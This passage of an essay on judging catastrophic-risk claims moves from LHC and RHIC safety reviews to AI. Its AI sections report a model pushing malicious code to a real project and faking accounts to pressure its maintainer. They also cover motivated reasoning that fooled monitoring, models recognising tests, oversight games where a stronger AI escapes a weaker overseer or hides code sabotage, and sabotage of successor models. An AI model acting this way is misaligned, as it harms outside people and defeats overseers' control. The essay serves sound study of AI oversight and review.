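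There are better questions to ask about the quality of the work. Five of the eight white dwarfs came from a single 2007 paper, and the astronomers who observed them could hardly have known that anyone would use their measurements to show a collider was safe. Without those five, three would remain, and one is enough if the measurements and the theory are right. Michelangelo Mangano told an audience at Oxford that if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, a suitable white dwarf would have had less than a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of surviving. But that figure doesn't allow for a mistake affecting all eight stars. A judge could also have seen, without following any equations, that nobody had answered Rainer Plaga's point about lighter black holes.

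A judge looking for neglect and credulity would have found that CERN was careful about what it told the public. Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small. When the astronomer Martin Rees put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million, Ellis contacted him and obtained a statement that Rees had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. At a CERN talk in August 2008, Ellis asked people to raise their hands if they thought microscopic black holes would be stable, then reminded them that he was holding a laser. Johnson took this as a warning to dissenters. It was more likely a joke, but a judge would have had good reason to ask witnesses under oath whether anyone at CERN was keeping doubts private.

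Bias would have been the easiest problem to show. Most of the 2008 reviewers worked for CERN, and Steven Giddings was expecting a visiting position there while he worked on the black hole paper. Johnson said that a drug company relying on a safety panel like this would face an enormous scandal.

A judge using these tests would probably have found serious questions about bias and the quality of the work, and could have stopped the LHC for years. Johnson called his preliminary assessment "unpromising for CERN". But he thought a disaster unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the machine.

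### Stopping sound research

An order to stop the LHC would have delayed the discovery of the Higgs boson, the particle associated with mass, which the collider found in 2012. Physicists would also have had to wait for their best evidence that the collider could not make the black holes people feared, because that evidence came from its data.

The tests are also too easy to fail. Most ambitious experiments involve new theory, complicated analysis and a close community of researchers who badly want results. Johnson's tests would pick up these features whether or not the experiment was dangerous. Since a global catastrophe always outweighs a delay, a plaintiff with a frightening enough story could stop almost any experiment. Johnson recognized this problem and wrote that judges who stopped every experiment they could not understand would become "marionettes" of frivolous objectors. He hoped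 his tests would make judges' skepticism more discriminating, but he didn't say how badly an institution has to do on them before a judge should act.

The German judges had the opposite problem. They examined the plaintiff's claim closely but largely trusted the government, which had accepted the prevailing scientific view. Combining the two approaches would be better. A plaintiff would first have to describe a coherent mechanism that passes a quick check by a specialist. The judge would apply Johnson's tests to the laboratory only after that.

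The judge could also order something less drastic than a shutdown, such as a written answer to a specific objection. American judges can appoint their own experts, so a judge in the LHC case could have asked an astrophysicist with no connection to CERN to review Plaga's point about lighter black holes, which might have taken a few weeks.

### Posner's board

Unlike a court, Richard Posner's proposed federal board would not have needed to wait for someone to sue, and it could have examined a collider before anyone built it. But it would still have needed a way to decide which risks were "undue".

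Posner showed how cost-benefit analysis might work for RHIC. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster per year, or 1 in a million over ten years, which is half the widely quoted upper bound. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting because the loss might come some years later. His calculation for the ten years was

$2.1 billion in benefits − $1.7 billion in costs − (10⁻⁶ × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

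so RHIC was not quite worth running. Posner admitted that he had plucked the benefits, $250 million a year, "out of the air". He valued each life at only $50,000 because he thought people would pay very little to avoid a tiny risk, then doubled the total to account for future generations.

Johnson changed the benefits to $350 million a year and the value of a life to $35,000, which gave RHIC a net gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have forgotten to double the total for future generations, but correcting this still leaves a gain of about $950 million. He also objected that a death is just as bad whether it was likely or not. With the more usual $5 million per life, the expected loss is about $30 billion, far more than any benefit Posner or Johnson assumed. A board that used this method could get almost any answer by adjusting its assumptions, although it could at least publish them for others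 to dispute. As an American board, it would also have no authority over CERN.

### The 2014 request

In February 2014 Johnson and another law professor, Michael Baram, asked for an outside review of RHIC in an article for the *International Business Times*. They argued that the 1999 review was out of date because Brookhaven had upgraded the collider to produce many more collisions and was running it at lower energies. They suggested that a new federal commission on the national laboratories look into it.

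The request for a new review was reasonable. The published bounds did not cover the extra years and collisions, and the reviewers' own models predicted more strangelets at lower energies. But RHIC had been running for more than thirteen years, and its detectors had found no strangelets. A new review would very likely have concluded that the machine was safe, and it would have cost little compared with running the collider.

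Brookhaven continued without a new safety assessment, and the government does not seem to have ordered one. The laboratory had no legal duty to respond, since American law left the decision about acceptable risk to the agency funding the experiment.

### What an outside decision-maker adds

A judge or a board member will never know as much about strangelets as the people who study them, but some outside technical help is available. In 2008, the German parliament's research service had a physicist on its staff examine the black hole question (Lübbert 2008, in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN*). Someone in his position can follow much of the argument and does not need time on the collider to advance his career. He would still depend on particle physicists for the most specialized steps, so he might well miss a mistaken assumption that they all shared.

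An outside decision-maker mainly adds authority. Adrian Kent could point out that Brookhaven's website was directing readers to a report its authors had since corrected, but he could not make the laboratory change the site. Even without expertise in particle physics, an outside body could have forced that change, and could have required Brookhaven to seek fresh approval after the correction and to update its review when it changed how RHIC ran. It could also have set the acceptable risk before anyone calculated the actual risk.

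A permanent body would judge such claims better than a court, because a court has to wait for a lawsuit and work with what the plaintiffs provide. Kent, Calogero and Plaga had written the most careful criticism of the collider reviews, but none of them was a plaintiff. The plaintiffs in Hawaii, Wagner and Sancho, filed their main response a week late and offered no substantial written evidence that the United States had any control over the LHC.

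## Testing AI catastrophe claims

A permanent body set up today would also receive claims about artificial intelligence, and the physicists' methods would only partly work on them.

At Los Alamos, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know how readily nitrogen fuses, but they could use physics to set a limit that the true rate was unlikely to exceed. Nobody has such a limit for the behavior of a large AI model. Its developers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. They do not write its rules, and they cannot tell from the weights what it will do in a new situation. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as writing in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work".

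The 1946 policy of exaggerating the danger does apply to AI. In an approach researchers call AI control, a company can assume that its model is hostile and ask whether the model could do serious harm with the access it has. This doesn't require knowing the model's goals, but someone still has to estimate the upper limit of its abilities, which gets harder as models improve.

The physicists could count similar cosmic-ray collisions that had ended harmlessly, but there is no comparable natural record for AI, so both sides use analogies instead. People who expect catastrophe often point to evolution, which favored survival and reproduction but produced humans who crave ice cream. Skeptics point to electricity and the internet, which took decades to spread and which people learned to manage.

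The safety record of existing AI is weak evidence about the safety of future models. A record can put a limit on future risk only if the system stays roughly the same, and AI companies replace their models every few months with more capable ones. Even a written safety argument can go out of date quickly. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that certain passages covered only failures similar to those it had found in that model, "not all future alignment risks".

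Layered arguments, like the one about black holes at the LHC, are easier to adapt to AI. A company can train a model to behave well, monitor it in case the training fails, and contain it in case the monitoring fails. Giddings and Mangano could connect the layers of their argument by showing that any black hole able to consume the Earth would consume certain stars faster, but AI developers have no comparable result. Their layers may even fail together, since a model that can deceive its trainers may also be able to deceive its monitors.

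### A claim and a denial

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make one of the strongest catastrophe claims in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task, with anything like current methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews the book and finds the case intriguing but unproven. Together with MIRI's own summary, his review makes it possible to separate the argument into premises:

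| Premise | What people could check now |
|---|---|
| AI abilities will not level off near the human level | Whether models keep improving after they pass the best people at a task |
| Training an AI to succeed at long tasks makes it push past obstacles, including human ones | Whether models respect a prohibition that stops them from finishing a task |
| Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend | Whether good behavior in training carries over to unfamiliar situations |
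| A superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat humanity | Only part of it, such as whether security and monitoring hold against today's models |
| Safety methods that work on weaker AI will fail on the first one able to kill everyone | Whether methods weaken gradually or suddenly as models improve |

The last premise may matter most. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier safety methods to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus replies that they do not explain why later systems should differ so sharply from earlier ones. If abilities grow gradually, developers might learn from each generation how to make the next one safer. A commenter on *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong similarly objects that MIRI's case effectively depends on very fast progress near the human level.

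Kraus also criticizes the book's story about a fictional AI called Sable, which at the start can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. He thought it implausible that the makers of such an AI would do no real safety testing. He was right about that detail, since by 2026 companies and governments were routinely testing new models for dangerous behavior, but that doesn't mean the tests are good enough.

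Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the opposite case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They accept that AI abilities may grow indefinitely, but deny that this must give AI systems dangerous power. They expect organizations to test an AI on minor work before trusting it with anything important, so a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never get control of a factory. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to also help detect it. They expect companies to keep people in charge because poorly controlled systems make costly mistakes.

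Researchers can also check these premises by measuring how much authority organizations give to AI agents and how much testing they do first. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events, and that it will not outperform them at persuading others to act against their own interests. Testing the second prediction would require more than comparing how much money AI and human fundraisers raise for charity, since many people give willingly.

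"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative risk". The term means that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could help to settle it. The paper's example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further observations resolved the uncertainty. Dangerous strangelets would also fit the definition. The category is useful, but it gives more reason to investigate than to relax. Astronomers kept watching YR4 because a 2 percent chance of impact was high.

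### When the stated risk is large

The argument-failure formula, which allows for the chance that an argument is wrong, mostly raised the tiny risks in the collider reports. It has a different effect on a large one. Suppose someone argues that AI has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. A reader gives the argument an even chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 5 percent if it were not. The total is

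0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 47.5 percent

Raising the 90 percent to 99 would bring the total only to 52 percent. What matters far more is how likely the reader thinks the argument is to be sound and, for a reader who gives it little credit, the fallback figure of 5 percent:

| Chance that the argument is sound | Risk if it is not | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 5 percent | 81.5 percent |
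| 50 percent | 5 percent | 47.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent | 45 percent |
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 13.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.1 percent | 9 percent |
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 6 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |

The fallback covers every other route to disaster, such as a weaker version of the same argument turning out to be true, or terrorists using AI to make a weapon. So refuting Yudkowsky and Soares would not bring the total to zero.

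Neither input is easy to estimate. If the five premises in their argument were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. But they are not independent, because whether training instills the right goals and whether old safety methods keep working both depend on how neural networks generalize. One discovery could settle both. Calogero warned against multiplying probabilities across the arguments for RHIC's safety for the same reason, and here too the product is probably too low. The premises of the denial are also linked, since careful testing protects people only if deception is detectable.

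Now take a developer's argument that its new model has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If the argument has a 1 percent chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the total is

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or eleven times the stated figure. As with the collider reports, a smaller stated figure would hardly help. The developer would do better to reduce the chance of error, or to add safeguards that would still work if the argument failed.

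The limits that Kent and Calogero proposed for physics experiments cannot settle the AI dispute. Even the lowest total in the table, 1 percent, means about 83 million expected deaths among 8.3 billion people. To pass the asteroid test of one in a billion per year, a skeptic would need to be almost perfectly certain that the argument fails and that nothing else about AI could kill everyone, and few people can be that certain. A government that goes ahead with AI development has to argue that the benefits justify the risk, or that stopping would be more dangerous.

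### A Compton constant for AI

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) propose calculating the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. One of them, Max Tegmark, had earlier studied how survivor bias affects estimates of physics risks. They call the probability the "Compton constant", after the highest chance of igniting the atmosphere that Arthur Compton would supposedly accept. They give his figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times what Pearl Buck reported, but call the story apocryphal.

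Their method treats oversight as a game between a weaker AI, the Guard, and a stronger one, the Houdini, which tries to get past it. They score both with Elo ratings, as in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where H and G are the two players' ratings at that particular game. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard should win about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues had many language models play four games, then measured how each model's skill as Guard or Houdini rose with its general ability.

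They used the results to study a plan for controlling AI in stages. People trust a weak AI to oversee a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Three stages with an 80 percent chance each would succeed together only 51 percent of the time, but one large jump might do worse. For each game, Engels and colleagues worked out the best number of stages when the final AI was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

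| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7 percent |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5 percent |
| Backdoor Code | Notice sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0 percent |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4 percent |

The result for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

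These numbers measure how well oversight works against an AI that is already hostile, because the researchers told the Houdinis to resist oversight. Engels and colleagues do not present them as estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and they are not, but the researchers hope that more realistic games will eventually provide such an estimate. Suppose a future AI has a 10 percent chance of trying to escape, a 90 percent chance of succeeding if it tries, and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it succeeds. The overall risk is then 1.8 percent, and the games would provide only the 90 percent figure. Even that figure depends on whether spotting sabotage in a short program resembles supervising a superintelligence.

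The proposal is more useful for showing how risk builds up over time. If each new generation of AI brings a probability *p* of permanently losing control, and generations arrive at intervals of τ, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

If a new generation of models comes out each year and each carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent in 6.6 years. At a 1 percent risk, that takes 69 years. A risk that is acceptable for one release may therefore be unacceptable for an industry that releases models constantly. Engels and colleagues point out that AI has no numerical safety limits, whereas American standards require less than one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of core damage for nuclear reactors.

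A Compton constant for AI would be based on a calculation, unlike Compton's own number, but so far the argument connecting that calculation to the real danger is weak.

### Safety cases

AI companies have started to borrow the safety case from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It makes the developer responsible for showing that the system is safe, and critics can challenge specific steps in the argument.

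On September 28, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because AI systems become complex in new ways as their abilities increase.

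OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November 18, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also describes precautions that could support a safety case. Its most advanced training runs have no live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An outsider with access could verify the 35 seconds, but it is harder to judge whether that is fast enough, because the answer depends on what the model could do in the meantime.

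Some proposed safety cases would rely on control, meaning that a model could not cause a disaster even if it tried. Researchers have published an outline for such a case, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has demonstrated one.

Testing before release can also miss concerning behavior. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent, an AI that carries out tasks by itself. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the most concerning behavior emerged only after this review, during monitored use by staff. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated approval. A safety case would then need regular revision.

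Older industries have also found that safety cases can encourage complacency. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, and its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for decades. An AI company's staff could easily make the same assumption about a model that has behaved well for months. The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that asking people to prove a system safe encourages them to look for evidence that it is, and that they should instead try to show it is unsafe. Calogero's argument for red teams is similar.

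### What happened in July 2026

Small failures may be the best evidence available, though the collider physicists largely lacked them. An AI can ignore its instructions without harming anyone, and people can then study what happened. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had such a case on July 28, 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking ability. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do.

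The most serious case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to retrieve protected data from a small network that AISI had built. When its permitted attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), nobody suffered any real harm. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model took actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

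That rate does not apply to ordinary use. According to Anthropic, an error in the instructions had ruled out the intended solution, so the model could hardly succeed within the rules. AISI urged caution, telling The Record that its own test design had partly enabled the behavior. It added that the behavior was more severe than it had expected.

The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They started from a summary of the model's earlier work, like those AI agents use to keep track of long tasks, and inserted evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

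After about four additions, the model more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. But its behavior did not change, and with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They interpret this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on. Mythos 5 did this more than the other models they tested, but six of the seven models compared frequently attacked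 in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day and called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", Constantin reports. It found that newer models began the attack far less often in replays. The two organizations disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from models recognizing tests more often. Järviniemi and colleagues thought recognition might explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, and they left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognized simulations too often. Physicists did not have this problem, because gold nuclei collide in the same way whether or not a detector is running.

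Motivated reasoning also threatens the layered approach to safety, since a single fault can weaken two layers. Anthropic concluded that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic attributed its recent incidents to poor operational security as well as to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

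The July incident supports two premises in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The model pushed past an obstacle, and it did not act on its own correct answers about harm. MIRI had warned that an AI could pass an ethics test without sharing human values. But Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a test exposed the problem before anyone was harmed, which is how they expect organizations to learn. They had already acknowledged some deceptive behavior in leading models.

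The incident should change people's minds only to the extent that it was more likely under one view than the other. Suppose a reader gives the catastrophe argument a 10 percent chance of being sound, and thinks such an incident was 90 percent likely if the argument is sound and 60 percent likely if it isn't. The incident should then raise the reader's estimate from 10 percent to only about 14 percent. It would count for much more if the skeptics had said beforehand that nothing like it would happen. The incident also doesn't show that an AI could defeat humanity, which is a separate premise.

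### How far the estimates differ

Experts' published estimates of AI catastrophe range from almost nothing to near certainty:

| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, to a *New York Times* columnist | AI kills the columnist | 99.5 percent |
| MIRI's research leadership | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response | Over 90 percent |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, in April 2024 | An existential threat from AI | Over 50 percent |
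| Hinton, on what he would tell governments | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years | 10 percent |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in 2023 | Loss of control, as Engels and colleagues describe it | 10 to 20 percent |
| Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks | Loss of control, as Engels and colleagues describe it | Negligible |

The estimates vary partly because they use different outcomes and assumptions. Losing control of an AI is not the same as extinction, and MIRI's figure assumes that governments do little. Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking everyone the same thing. In a 2023 survey of about 2,800 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median 3 percent chance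 that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, was 0.38 percent. Both studies predate today's models, so the same people might answer differently now.

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. They argue that a probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. They are right that the existing estimates are personal judgments, and nobody should treat them like the odds of a car accident. But a government that allows or forbids a new AI model is acting on some view of the risk, and stating that view as a number at least lets others ask what would change it.

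Participants in the 2022 tournament had months to exchange arguments, but the two groups barely converged. The institute then brought together 22 people for a closer discussion. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptical group with 0.12 percent, both close to where they had started. Their estimates were much closer for a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. They seem to have disagreed largely about how soon AI could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and about how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs.

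Public debates have had a similar result. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has debated both Narayanan and Kapoor, and his colleague Eli Lifland has debated Kapoor. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group thanked the pair for their effort and disputed six of their theses, including the idea that society can give "speculative" risks a low priority. Kapoor and Narayanan later answered a different critic in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They wrote that they did not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and that hospitals, schools and power grids faced real risks from AI-assisted hacking, but they still preferred strengthening defenses to restricting the models. They noted that the two camps already agree on some measures, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection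 for safety researchers, none of which requires settling the probability of catastrophe first.

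## Reviewing AI claims from outsiders and insiders

Anyone with a good physics library could check the arguments about RHIC, because the evidence came from the Moon, the stars and published experiments. Most of the evidence about advanced AI belongs to the companies that build it. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

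The figure matters because AI that speeds up AI research could produce new models faster than anyone can test them. An outsider who suspected Anthropic of understating the figure could not have proved it. The public learned of the difference between the two versions because Anthropic had shown the private one to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### METR at Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before under much tighter restrictions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but did neither. Even a review of this kind can find weak arguments. In May, METR (2026) concluded that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's case about automated research on Anthropic's evidence alone,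 but other evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, which anticipated changes to Anthropic's report.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that its six members have company equipment, desks and much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it set in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

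METR published the first large result on November 5. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full time, and had interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about thirteen times the labor of the Bevalac committee. METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

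In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing this confidential material could help rival developers move faster. METR was free to reveal that redactions had affected its report, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Adrian Kent found the mistake in the RHIC review by working through its published numbers, but someone in his position could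 not do the same with METR's report.

Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask for the redacted material, and the company refused a week later. In the reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off. Commercial secrecy is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason not to let a second group of experts read it in confidence, which White did not offer.

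### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes among the groups it had worked with. Such testing usually came shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model could sabotage its successor while the model is still used only by the company's staff. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot judge from the model alone.

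In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
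- Models have not attempted it during use by OpenAI's staff.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, another nonprofit, will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's tests detect things like deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than a reviewer.

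OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and any extra access they request, and that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, though outsiders need the most help assessing those. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps gossip out of the reports but gives OpenAI some control over its employees' testimony. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

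Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on September 12 to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Transluce intends to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, when OpenAI could still keep that promise.

### Governments and international panels

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, use public money to employ their own testers. AISI has published embarrassing results, including some that reflect badly on its own tests, as with the July 2026 incident. But both bodies have relied on companies' cooperation to see unreleased models.

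Two other groups review research that is already public. More than 100 experts write the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. People nominated by some 30 governments and several international organizations advise the writers. The report's second edition came out in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries, and they summarize evidence without recommending particular policies.

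| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it can examine | Who controls publication | Power to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider panels, 1999–2008 | The laboratory or its governing council | Mostly the members' usual employers and funders | Published science and the machine's design | The panel wrote the report, and the laboratory chose what to publicize | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic pays no fee but supplies free use of its models | Internal data, tools and staff | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | None |
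| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing and equipment | A handful of models, and selected tests and records | Transluce, after redactions, and only about released models | None, but a committee of OpenAI's board receives the full findings |
| AISI | The British government | Taxpayers | What companies agree to share | AISI, within its agreements with companies | None |
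| International AI Safety Report | Governments choose the chair and nominate advisers | Mainly the British government | Published research | The chair and writers | None |
| UN panel | The General Assembly | UN member states | Published research | The panel | None |

The reviewers who are most independent of AI companies also have the least access to the companies' information. The physicists did not have to choose between independence and access, since a retired astronomer could have checked the white dwarf data as easily as CERN could. An institution that wants both when reviewing AI needs either a company's permission or a law that grants it access.

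### How independent are the evaluators?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced the terms. METR itself had disclosed that some of its people had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shared a research center with some of them. An accountant with such close ties to a client would often have to give up the audit.

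In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a similar complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that want companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He traces much of the organizations' money to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, and finds the same people moving between evaluators, funders and AI companies. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he criticizes the forum's standard on conflicts of interest. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard does nothing about an evaluator's hope that the company will invite it back.

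That hope is harder to remove than a fee. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but could not do this work without an invitation. Its finding about the early-warning threshold shows it is willing to contradict the company in public. This was a mild test because Anthropic says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions about acceleration, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already calling for a slower pace. A finding that could delay a profitable release would be a better test of an evaluator.

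Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Even with legal authority, examiners can grow too close to a bank. In June, Sanneh (2026) reported in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* that US government auditors had again criticized the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, for not requiring rotation of the case managers on its supervisory teams. AI evaluators could rotate too, though few people have the skills. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

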